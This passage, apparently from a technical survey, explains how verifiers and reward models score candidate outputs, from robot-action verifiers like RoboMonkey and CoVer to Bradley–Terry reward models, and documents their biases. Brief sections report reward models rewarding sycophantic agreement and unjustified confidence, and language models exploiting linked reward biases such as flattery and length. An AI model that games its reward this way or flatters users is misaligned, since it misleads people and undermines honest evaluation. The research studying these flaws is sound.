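The last term does not shrink as the system draws more candidates. If a driving model mistakes a shadow for a kerb, nearly all its plans will swerve, and their agreement will make the swerve look reliable. Adding candidates from other models helps only to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

Majority voting also fails when one wrong answer is more probable than the right one, because adding draws makes the most probable answer more likely to win. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. A majority vote is then right 32% of the time with 5 draws and 15% with 25. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would be right 68% and 85% of the time.

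The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any other answer, even if it gets less than half of them. An answer with a 30% chance of being sampled will usually win a large vote if the wrong votes are split among many different answers. This is probably why voting more than doubled accuracy in Hou's school-mathematics test. Even there, the right answer was in the pool but lost the vote on 31.7% of the questions, and recovering it would take information from outside the pool.

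### RoboMonkey: training a verifier on measured errors

A *verifier* is a model that scores candidates before a system chooses one. Robotics datasets are well suited to training verifiers on error because they record what a demonstrator did in each situation. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) built a verifier for vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output the robot's next movement. Each action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, and one for whether the gripper is open or closed.

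The training procedure has five steps:

1. Take a recorded situation from Bridge V2, a dataset of more than 40,000 robot-arm recordings. It includes an image, an instruction and the demonstrated action.
2. Sample many actions for that situation from an existing robot model. Group similar actions and keep one from each group, so that the comparisons cover varied movements.
3. Compute the root mean squared error (RMSE) of each action against the demonstrated one. RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error, so it ranks the actions in the same order.
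4. Form every possible pair and label the action with the lower error as preferred. Three actions with errors of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.25, for example, give three labelled pairs.
5. Train a scorer to give the preferred action the higher score, using a Bradley–Terry loss. The scorer is a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model with an output layer that produces a single number.

An extra term in the loss pushes the difference between two scores towards the difference between the two errors, so the scorer learns how much better one action is than the other. In the example above, the errors differ by 0.04, 0.11 and 0.15. The weight of this term slightly affected the scorer's F1, a measure of classification accuracy. F1 was 0.83 without the term, 0.85 with a small weight and 0.81 with a weight ten times larger.

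The team produced 20 million comparisons this way without asking anyone to judge an action, so the reward model's preferences come from a distance formula.

At run time, the system has no demonstrated action to compare with. In tests on a physical robot, it first sampled five actions from OpenVLA, an openly available robot model. The gripper setting was decided by majority vote among the five, because averaging open and closed would be meaningless. For the other six numbers, the system fitted a Gaussian distribution to the five samples and drew 16 new candidates from it, which takes less computation than running OpenVLA 16 times. The verifier scored the candidates, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The cycle takes about 0.65 seconds, too slow for tasks that need rapid control.

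The Gaussian step can bring back the problem of blended answers because a Gaussian has only one peak. If half the samples passed an obstacle at −2 and half at +2, the fitted curve would centre on the obstacle, and about 38% of the new candidates would fall within 1 of it. The verifier would then have to reject paths that the robot model never generated.

To estimate how much selection could reduce error, Kwok and colleagues took 1,000 recorded situations, generated 10,000 actions for each and kept the one closest to the demonstration. This oracle selection cut OpenVLA's error by 59.3%. It also gave a lower error than OpenVLA's single best prediction when the candidates were just over 100 actions drawn uniformly at random. Random actions contain no information about the task, so that improvement came entirely from using the demonstration to select among them. Oracle results are therefore a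 poor guide to what a verifier can achieve without the demonstration.

Using the trained verifier to choose among 64 OpenVLA actions reduced error by 21% compared with taking OpenVLA's single most probable action. The verifier also had lower error than majority voting at every pool size tested. The 21% figure probably overstates the verifier's benefit, because the test situations came from the same collection of demonstrations as its training pairs.

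### Ranking errors or predicting them

A more obvious design would train the verifier to predict each action's RMSE and select the action with the lowest prediction. Kwok and colleagues trained such a version to compare with the one trained on preferences. In familiar situations, the preference version did only slightly better. On recordings with unfamiliar instructions and surroundings, its selections had a 6% lower action error when each version chose among 64 candidates. The comparison measured only action error, so it does not show which version would complete more tasks.

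They attribute the difference to learning relative comparisons. A small example suggests why that could help. Suppose two actions in an easy scene have errors of 0.05 and 0.07, and two in a hard scene have errors of 0.30 and 0.32. A model that predicts 0.06 for both easy actions and 0.31 for both hard ones is off by only 0.01 each time, but it cannot choose within either pair because it has learned only how difficult each scene is. In preference training, the loss subtracts one action's score from the other's, so anything that raises or lowers both equally cancels out, and the scorer has to learn what distinguishes the actions.

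### RoVer and CoVer

*RoVer* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of label with a much smaller verifier, training only 40 million of its 200 million parameters. It creates the training actions without sampling a robot model. It adds random noise to the demonstrated action, then makes two more actions from the noisy one, by stepping roughly towards the demonstration and by stepping away from it. The verifier learns to rank the three by RMSE.

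RoVer also learns to predict the direction from an action to the demonstrated one. At run time, it takes several proposals from the robot model, adds more candidates along the predicted direction and executes the highest-scoring one. With the same number of candidates, following the predicted direction worked better than adding undirected noise for two of the three robot models in the simulated tests. The results were less consistent for the third, MoDE. MoDE outputs a short sequence of actions at a time, and RoVer scored only the first action in each.

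Those tests used CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot tries to follow five instructions in a row. The average number completed rose from 3.19 to 3.33 with the weakest model, from 3.61 to 3.84 with the middle one and from 4.01 to 4.12 with MoDE. Dai and colleagues tried several candidate budgets and these are their best results, so the gains might be smaller with a budget fixed in advance. They do not report the action error of the selected candidates.

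CoVer, a verifier from a team that overlaps with RoboMonkey's, is trained by contrast instead of on error labels (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*). Each training batch contains many scenes, each with its instruction and demonstrated action. The model learns to score each scene higher with its own action than with any other action in the batch, so it needs no examples of failure, which robot datasets rarely contain.

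Although CoVer never trains on measured errors, it tends to select actions close to the demonstration. On recordings kept out of training, the average RMSE of its choice fell as the pool grew:

| Candidates | RMSE of the selected action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.166 |
| 2 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.149 |
| 16 | 0.147 |

The total reduction is 11%. More than half of it came from adding a second candidate, and only about a tenth of it came from going from 4 candidates to 16. This is not directly comparable with RoboMonkey's 21% because that result used a larger pool and situations drawn from the training collection.

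CoVer also varies the instruction. Before the robot starts, a separate model rewrites the user's request in eight ways, and the robot model proposes five actions for each version. CoVer scores all 40 against the original request, selects the wording whose actions have the highest average score, and then picks the best action for that wording. Some of its benefit therefore comes from a more varied pool of actions. However, using one randomly chosen rewording without a verifier hardly changed the success rate.

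### Does lower action error complete more tasks?

None of these studies directly tests how a selector's action error relates to its success rate. Such a test would keep the robot model and the candidates fixed and compare the action errors and success rates of several selectors of different accuracy. The available evidence is mainly success rates with and without each verifier. It includes tests of RoboMonkey by other teams, one of them reported in *VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rival verifier.

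| Verifier | Robot model | Test | Success without verifier | Success with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonkey | OpenVLA | Four simulated tasks | about 38% | 47.5% |
| RoboMonkey | OpenVLA | Physical robot, unfamiliar tasks | 35% | 60% |
| RoboMonkey | OpenVLA | Ten long simulated tasks | 49.8% | 56.5% |
| RoboMonkey, tested by Zhao and colleagues | OpenVLA | Four simulated tasks | 37.0% | 40.5% |
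| RoboMonkey, tested by Zhao and colleagues | π0-FAST | Four simulated tasks | 57.0% | 58.5% |
| RoboMonkey, tested by the CoVer team | π0 | Four simulated tasks, difficult wording | 41.5% | 7.5% |
| CoVer | π0 | Four simulated tasks, difficult wording | 41.5% | 57.0% |
| CoVer | π0 | Three simulated tasks with distracting objects, difficult wording | 29.7% | 61.0% |
| RoVer | Diffusion Policy | Physical robot, seven conditions | 72.9% | 88.6% |

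RoboMonkey and CoVer both lowered action error and, in their developers' tests, raised success. RoboMonkey's success rate on the four simulated tasks also rose from 37.5% to 46.3% as its verifier was trained on more error-labelled comparisons. If the additional labels mainly made the verifier better at recognising low-error actions, this increase supports a link between lower error and success.

The independent tests make the size of the benefit less certain. In simulation, RoboMonkey tried several numbers of candidates and reported the best result for each task. Zhao and colleagues used eight candidates throughout and found a gain of 3.5 points with OpenVLA over 200 trials per method, which is well within chance variation. Success rose from 54% to 70% at putting an eggplant in a basket but fell from 22% to 12% at putting a carrot on a plate. On the physical robot, RoboMonkey raised success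 from 35% to 60%, or from 14 to 24 successes in 40 attempts. This is better evidence of a real effect, but 40 attempts are too few to measure its size.

RoboMonkey's fall to 7.5% with π0 suggests that a verifier trained on one robot model's actions may not work with another's. In the CoVer study, Kwok and colleagues give two likely causes. RoboMonkey's verifier was trained on OpenVLA's actions, which are distributed very differently from π0's. π0 also plans several movements at once, so choosing each step separately can break up a coherent sequence. The small gain with π0-FAST shows that performance doesn't always collapse this way, though that test also used easier instructions.

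One comparison in the RoboMonkey study weakens the case for a link between lower action error and task success. V-GPS, an earlier verifier, was trained by reinforcement learning to estimate how much future reward an action will bring. It lowered action error by 6%, but OpenVLA completed fewer simulated tasks with V-GPS than alone. On the physical robot, OpenVLA's success rate was 30% with V-GPS and 35% without it, a difference of only two attempts out of 40. V-GPS's action error also began to rise beyond eight candidates, and the task tests used ten or more, so its selections there may have been worse than the 6% suggests. Even so, the results show that a modest reduction in average error does not guarantee more completed tasks.

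Average error can diverge from task success because it weights every moment of a task equally, while success often depends on a few of them. A one-centimetre miss hardly matters while the arm crosses an empty table, but it can make the robot lose the object when the gripper closes. Average error also ignores the direction of a miss. OpenVLA often hit a wall while carrying the eggplant to the basket. An action one centimetre closer to that wall than the demonstrated path has the same RMSE as one a centimetre farther away.

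Recorded situations also leave out what happens after a mistake. When the robot is running, each action changes the next situation, so a small error can lead to a situation that no demonstrator encountered. A verifier with low error on the recordings can still choose bad actions there.

### What error labels teach a verifier to prefer

A verifier trained on error labels can be no better than the labels. Suppose its training data include the two-path obstacle, with drivers passing at +2 on 60% of days. On those days the colliding path at 0 is closer to the recording than the safe path at −2, so 60% of the labels for that pair rank the colliding path higher. More data would only reinforce this ranking. When the pool contains no path at +2, an accurately trained verifier will select the colliding path.

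RoVer's predicted direction has a similar weakness. For an action in front of the obstacle, some training examples point left and the others point right. If both directions were equally common, they would cancel out, leaving no useful direction where the robot most needs one. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the broader limitation that closeness to an expert is only a proxy for a good action.

CoVer avoids comparing errors, but it also treats the recorded action as the only correct match for its scene. If another action in the batch would have worked equally well, training still lowers that action's score. This is probably rare, because most other actions in the batch belong to unrelated scenes.

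Giving the verifier better information does not change how its training labels are chosen. Zhao and colleagues argue that actions which look almost the same can have very different results, so their verifier also receives depth measurements and produces written reasoning about the positions of objects. With OpenVLA, it raised success on the four simulated tasks from 37% to 55%, but only to 42% without the depth input. In each training pair, the preferred action is the one with the lower RMSE, as in RoboMonkey, although the paper's main description says it is the one that makes better progress on the task. Depth measurements can help a verifier work out which action a demonstrator would have taken, and this evidently improves success. But if two actions are equally close to the demonstration and only one causes a collision, the labels do not favor the safe one.

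Labels based on consequences can express that difference. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier for simulated household robots, which act through commands such as "pick up the apple". They asked a language model to rewrite successful task records to include realistic mistakes, such as trying to grasp a racket before finding it, and to explain whether each action was correct. The verifier learned to write a similar explanation followed by a yes or no, and the system ranked candidate actions by the share of yes verdicts. On two benchmarks, average success rose from 65% to 71% and from 44% to 49%. An untrained model in the same role brought no improvement. This approach avoids the blind spots of distance but introduces those of the language model, since the verifier has seen only the kinds of failure that the language model wrote.

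## How a reward model turns comparisons into a score

RoboMonkey's verifier learned from pairs of actions labelled by a distance formula. Reward models for text use the same kind of loss, but their labels usually come from people, who can prefer an output for reasons that no formula covers.

### From one comparison to a loss

Each training example has a prompt $x$, the response the labeller preferred, $y_w$, and the one the labeller rejected, $y_l$. The reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Its developers replace the layer that predicts the next word-piece with one that outputs a single number. The network takes the prompt and one response as input, and the new layer turns the network's internal vector at the last word-piece into the score $r(x,y)$.

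The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links two scores to a choice. It gives each option a positive strength $u$ and assumes that people choose option 1 over option 2 with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. Writing each strength as $u=e^r$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$ gives

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

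Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The loss for one pair is then

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(\Delta)=\log(1+e^{-\Delta}),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

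In the van scene, the reward model scored plan B, which passes the van with room, at 1.9 and plan C, which stops behind it, at 2.3. Suppose a labeller who can see the whole scene prefers B. The first row below gives the loss for that pair, and the other rows show how the loss would change if training moved the scores.

| Score of B (preferred) | Score of C | Gap | Predicted chance of choosing B | Loss | Push on the scores |
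|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 2.3 | −0.4 | 40% | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, the steepness of the loss, which sets how strongly the pair pushes B's score up and C's down. Pairs scored in the wrong order push the most strongly. The push never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers the loss on a pair with a single label. Conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gaps.

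The model also predicts preferences between outputs that nobody has compared. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the score gap is 0.85 for each pair, so A scores 1.69 higher than C and the model predicts that 84% of people will prefer A to C. If people instead split evenly between A and C, no set of scores can fit all three results.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that a reward model has little data for each response. A public leaderboard they describe ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model, whereas a response in a reward-model dataset typically appears in just one. Estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons, but $N$ responses used once each supply only $N/2$. Reward modelling still works because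 the network predicts scores from features of the text, so what it learns from one pair also applies to others. Sun, Shen and Ton prove that this training recovers the differences between scores, given enough data and true scores that vary smoothly with those features.

### What the comparisons leave open

Only differences enter the loss. Let $c(x)$ be any amount that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and add it to every score for that prompt. The gap becomes

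$$[r(x,y_w)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_l)+c(x)]=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l),$$

so every predicted probability and every loss stays the same. As Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes, the zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt.

A score of 2.3 means that a response should beat one with a score of 1.9 for the same prompt, but not that the response is good. A rule such as "show the answer only if it scores above 2" therefore needs its own test on answers of known quality. Scores for different prompts are not comparable either. Adding 5 to the score of every plan in the van scene would not change any prediction there, but it would put all four plans ahead of every plan in some other scene. In practice the network uses the same weights for all prompts, so its scores are somewhat related across prompts, but the training data never correct that relation. The rejection-sampling rule in Lambert's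 example has this weakness because it pools scores from five prompts.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores reflects how much people agree on which is better, not how much the difference matters. Suppose 95% of labellers prefer a cleanly written response to one with typing errors, but only 60% prefer a correct response to one with a false claim, because many don't notice the false claim. The first gap is 2.9 and the second is 0.4. If the two effects add, the reward model will score a clean response with a false claim 2.5 points above a correct response with typing errors.

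A single label also does not record why the rater made the choice. In Zhao's example, a rater compares two answers to a medical question and prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how the rater would choose between two longer answers. The model has to infer this from many other pairs, and its inferences are least reliable for responses unlike any in the data.

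### Why selection needs only the right order

For choosing among candidates, much of this does not matter. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same candidate on top. Doubling the scores in the van scene, or cubing them, still selects plan C. Sun, Shen and Ton call a learned score $\hat r$ *order consistent* with the true score $r$ if, for any two responses,

$$(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)(r_1-r_2)>0.$$

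"Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling" argues that a reward model should aim for order consistency, meaning that it ranks responses correctly, and doesn't need to give accurate preference probabilities. The argument holds for selection but not for every use of a reward model. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal trained model gives each response its original probability multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=1$, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by 2.7, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by 20. Doubling all the scores would therefore change the trained model, but not which response best-of-N selects.

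If only the order of the scores matters, the Bradley–Terry loss is one of several options. Sun, Shen and Ton tried a simpler one. They split each pair, labelled the preferred response 1 and the other 0, and trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label from one response at a time. The score is the classifier's output before conversion to a probability. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets of requests, and judged each reward model by the quality of the response it chose from 500 candidates.

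The classifiers generally selected better responses, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased. An existing reward model, not people, labelled the pairs, with random errors that were more frequent for close pairs, so the result depends on how well this imitates human mistakes.

The same experiments included comparisons between responses to different prompts. These comparisons helped most when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality, because a noisy annotator chooses between such responses almost at random. They would also help with the arbitrary zero, because if they link all the prompts, the scores can shift only by one common amount. The simulated annotator could make these comparisons because it already had a score for every response to every prompt, but a person choosing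 between a good recipe and a fair piece of tax advice may have no stable basis for the choice.

### Ratings, judges, rubrics and steps

Several other kinds of scorer do the same job as a Bradley–Terry reward model.

| Scorer | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | Prompt and one candidate | A number with no fixed zero |
| Rating model | Prompt and one candidate | A predicted rating, such as 1 to 5 |
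| Pairwise judge | Prompt and two candidates | The better candidate, or a tie |
| Reasoning judge | Prompt and one or more candidates | A written analysis, then a verdict or score |
| Rubric scorer | Prompt, one candidate and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion and a weighted total |
| Step scorer | Prompt and a solution divided into steps | A score for each step, which a formula combines |

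A rating model has an absolute scale, because the instructions can define 5 as "task completed". But if it learns by minimising squared error, it predicts the mean rating, so a response rated 1 by half the raters and 5 by the other half gets the same score of 3 as one that everyone rates 3. Coarse rating scales also produce many ties.

Ratings and comparisons can contradict each other even when they come from the same judge. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5-mini rate videos of robot attempts from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. They had it do the same with answers to questions about the videos. In 20.15% of the pairs in their training data, the ratings ranked the two items in the opposite order from the direct comparison.

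The method resolves these conflicts by keeping the comparisons and changing the ratings as little as possible. Suppose the comparisons rank four attempts from worst to best, and their ratings in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two ratings are the wrong way round, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, which rounds to 3. The new ratings are 1, 3, 3 and 5, which leaves the middle pair tied but no pair reversed. Compared with training on the original labels, the full procedure raised the agreement between the model's own ratings and comparisons from 64.8% to 71.9%, but raised its overall accuracy score only from 77.1 to 78.0.

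The form of the training labels affects how well a reward model compares candidates. RoboReward, an earlier model, learned only from 1-to-5 ratings. In tests by Wang and colleagues, its four-billion-parameter version scored 74.1 out of 100 on rating robot attempts but picked the right result (win, lose or tie) for 58.3% of pairs. A model of the same size that learned from both ratings and comparisons scored 73.2 on rating and picked the right result for 82.4% of pairs.

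Comparisons also matched human opinion more closely than separate ratings did. On 1,000 randomly chosen test items, the pairwise comparisons made by Wang and colleagues' final model had a rank correlation of 0.55 with human judgements, against 0.42 for its separate ratings. For RoboReward the figures were 0.49 and 0.38, and the other models they tested showed the same pattern. People may also be more consistent when they compare than when they rate, which could explain some of the difference.

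A pairwise judge gains accuracy, but judging every pair in a large pool takes many comparisons. A knockout tournament among 64 candidates needs only 63, though its result can depend on how the candidates are paired if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the robot data, fewer than 1% of groups contained such a cycle, but no group had more than three members, and larger pools offer far more opportunities for a cycle.

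A **reasoning judge** is a language model that writes an analysis before its verdict. The analysis lets it check a calculation or work through a proof, which a model that outputs a score in one pass can't do explicitly. Writing the analysis takes much longer, however, and the judge can still misjudge responses to problems it is able to solve. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had several language models solve a set of problems and then choose between two responses to each one. Depending on the model, the verdict was wrong on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems that the model had solved correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

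When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, the models' judging accuracy rose to about 95%. This suggests the models could match a response to a known answer, and their main difficulty was working out that answer while judging. The S2J method makes the judge write its own solution first. During reinforcement learning, half the judge's reward is for a correct solution and half is for a correct verdict. Creative tasks have no correct solution, so a separate reward model checks whether the judge's own attempt scores closer to the better response than to the worse one.

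With a seven-billion-parameter model, average judging accuracy on four benchmarks rose from about 67% to 72.7%. The S2J team reported a 16.2% reduction in the gap between solving and judging, compared with 6.9% when they rewarded only the verdict. This is good evidence that practice at solving while judging helps, beyond the effect of extra training. The experiments used models from 2025 and earlier, so the gap may differ in newer judges.

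A **rubric scorer** breaks quality into explicit criteria. For a question about combining two medicines, a rubric might give 5 points for naming the dangerous interaction, 2 for advising a call to a pharmacist and 1 for plain language. A language model checks each criterion, and a response that meets the first and third gets 6 out of 8. Unlike a bare score, this shows the reader why the response lost points. But the score ignores anything the rubric leaves out, so a response that meets all three criteria and also invents a dose still gets full marks.

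A **step scorer**, often called a process reward model, rates each step of a solution, so it can find where an argument went wrong or reject a wrong path before the solution is finished. People can label the steps, or software can estimate a step's value by continuing from it many times and counting how often the result is correct. The system then combines the step scores into one score, and the formula it uses can change which solution ranks first. Suppose one solution has 20 steps that each score 0.95 and another has 5 steps that each score 0.85. Multiplying the scores ranks the short solution higher (0.44 to 0.36), while taking the lowest score ranks the long one higher (0.95 to 0.85). Step scoring suits mathematics and code better than essays, where it is unclear what counts as a correct step.

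### What a score can express that distance cannot

A reward model can give high scores to several different answers. In the earlier example, drivers pass an obstacle at −2 or +2, and a path at 0 hits it. Suppose 99% of people prefer either safe path to the collision and split evenly between the two safe ones. The Bradley–Terry scores that fit these choices are 4.6 for both safe paths and 0 for the collision. Scoring by distance from a recorded path at +2 ranks the collision above the safe path at −2. Comparisons avoid this because labellers do not have to name one right answer. Zhao observes that, for an open-ended question, a labeller can often tell which response is safer or more helpful without being able to write the ideal one.

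Reward models can also respond to properties of the whole output. Deleting the word "not" from a long summary can reverse its meaning but barely changes its word-by-word distance from a reference. Whether an argument contradicts itself, or a story's ending fits its beginning, depends on passages that are far apart. A network that takes the entire text as input can learn to use such relations, but only if the labellers notice them, and labellers have their own biases.

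The same flexibility allows the model to reward features that nobody intended it to reward. If labellers prefer the more accurate response, and accurate responses in the data also tend to be longer, the model can lower its loss by scoring longer responses higher. Such a bias may not show up on ordinary data, because the feature and quality usually occur together there.

### Length and format

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of length and correctness in tests of five openly available reward models, reported in *One Bias After Another*. Four were recent models near the top of a public ranking, and the fifth was an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. The researchers collected a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school mathematics questions, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then used a language model to pad the correct solutions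 to an average of 477 words. A reward model that measures correctness should score the correct solution above the incorrect one just as often with the padding as without it.

The older model did no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, but it usually chose the correct solution when that solution was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the incorrect solution when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and seem to have overcorrected.

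A score should not ignore length altogether, because extra text can carry real information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that scores rise with length when it does, and that the relation flattens beyond about 100 word-pieces. Fein and colleagues isolated the effect of length by keeping the solution the same and adding only words.

Layout can have a similar influence. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures five style biases, including those related to the number of characters and paragraph breaks. Order also matters. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer among the four positions in a multiple-choice list, all five reward models showed a statistically significant preference for some positions, with deviations between 2% and 28%.

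### Confident wording

Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers. When only the correct answer carried this phrase, the models' accuracy at choosing it over the wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong answer, although the hedged one is more honest. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a related result, in which adding a higher stated confidence to an otherwise identical response raised its score. A system that selects outputs with such a model will tend to return confident answers whether or not the confidence is justified.

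Some of these biases have a simple form inside the network, which makes them easy to reduce. The researchers averaged the internal vectors for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction $p$ that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the vector $h$ of each new response before computing its score:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

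This correction needs no retraining. It reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models, and the same method reduced length bias and, in three of the models, position bias. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, was 70.1% before the corrections and between 69.3% and 70.1% after them. With 64 candidate solutions to each mathematics question, the length correction raised the accuracy of the selected solution only from 62.1% to 62.8%. A bias that is clear in a designed test can have little effect on selection when the candidates do not differ much in the relevant feature.

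### Agreement with the user

Flattery was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer, then added the user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. A model from the Allen Institute for AI agreed with the user 99.6% of the time when the user was right and 58% of the time when the user was wrong, so the 99.6% partly reflects a tendency to agree. Removing a direction for agreement reduced both useful and harmful agreement.

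A contaminated dataset can produce the same fault, because the loss does not account for why a feature predicts the label. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment that added flattering phrases to part of a preference dataset, making flattery a strong but unreliable sign of the preferred response. Of the methods compared, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model generally had the lowest accuracy on natural examples, particularly when much of the data was contaminated.

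A reward model's biases can also be connected. *Reward Bias Substitution* summarises earlier work which found that flattery and length occupy nearly the same region of one reward model's internal representation, and that a language model that learned to exploit one also produced more of the other. Correcting one bias may therefore lead to more exploitation of a related one. This matters more in large pools of outputs, where heavy selection on a flawed score can lower true quality.

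### Familiar styles and single words

When candidates come from several language models, a reward model may favour the style of one of them. Fein and colleagues scored 4,800 responses and measured how typical each was of the writing of ten language models. The correlation between reward and typicality averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, which means style was associated with roughly 4% to 16% of the variation in the ranking. These correlations do not prove that style caused the higher scores, because responses typical of a better language model may also be better.

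In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word-piece in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 word-pieces for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. The models overvalued common word-pieces. Their scores also distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, but this pattern reversed when the question was worded negatively. Models with similar training often ranked the word-pieces quite differently.

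In further tests with longer answers, references to gay, Black and Jewish people received systematically low scores. The researchers suggest that this may be a side effect of training against harmful content, where such words often appear in abuse. One-word answers are far from normal use, so tests that rely on them are better at revealing the model's associations than at predicting which of two full responses it would select.

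### Values from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the existing language model whose weights it starts with, rather than from the labellers or their comparisons. The comparisons cover only a small part of what people might ask, and the original model's tendencies can persist on requests outside that part.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined this with ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They used 54 versions of the one-word question, half positive and half negative, and two word lists from psychology, one for agency (such as "success" and "skills") and one for communion (such as "love" and "friends"). On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed on the negative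 questions. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

Two of the reward models showed such a gap even though they had the same developer and the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to forms of "Freedom". The researchers found the same split in the underlying language models, before and after instruction training, by comparing the probabilities that the models assigned to the words. They also compared the instruction-trained versions directly, pairing a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama than "Love" was in all 21 pairings.

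Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The difference appeared again and persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data. Two teams could therefore train on the same human comparisons with the same loss and still select different responses because they started from different language models.

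## What human judgement captures and where it errs

A reward model's scores can reproduce errors that people make consistently. Which errors people make depends partly on how developers ask for their judgements.

### Choices, ratings, marks and clicks

| Method | What the rater does | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better | A winner, or a tie |
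| Rating scale | Gives each response a number, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100 | A score for each response |
| Error marking | Highlights each fault and says how serious it is | A list of faults and a score |
| Thumbs up or down | Clicks, or doesn't, after getting an answer to their own question | Approval or complaint from some users |

In a pairwise choice, the rater doesn't have to decide what counts as a 4 out of 5, but the result doesn't show whether both responses were bad. Ratings do show this, although strict and lenient raters use the scale differently. Organisers can correct for this difference by subtracting each rater's average from their scores and dividing by the spread of those scores. A thumbs-up comes from the person who asked the question and knows what the answer is for. However, that person usually sees only one answer and doesn't have to click, so the clicks may not represent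 all users.

Translation researchers have developed detailed methods for marking errors. In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), a trained annotator highlights each error in a translation and gives it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) assigns 5 points to a major error, 1 to a minor one, 0.1 to a minor punctuation error and 25 to a passage too garbled to annotate. A translation's score is its total points averaged over annotators, so lower is better. A translation with one major mistranslation, one awkward phrase and one misplaced quotation mark scores 6.1.

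"Experts, Errors, and Context" tested weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the translation systems. The weight can decide individual comparisons. With a weight of 5, a sentence with one major error ranks below a sentence with four minor ones, by 5 penalty points to 4, but with a weight of 3 it would rank above it.

*Error Span Annotation* (ESA; Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) drops the categories. The annotator marks each error as minor or major, then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. In one example from the paper, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with the verb for entering data, and the annotator gave the translation 70.

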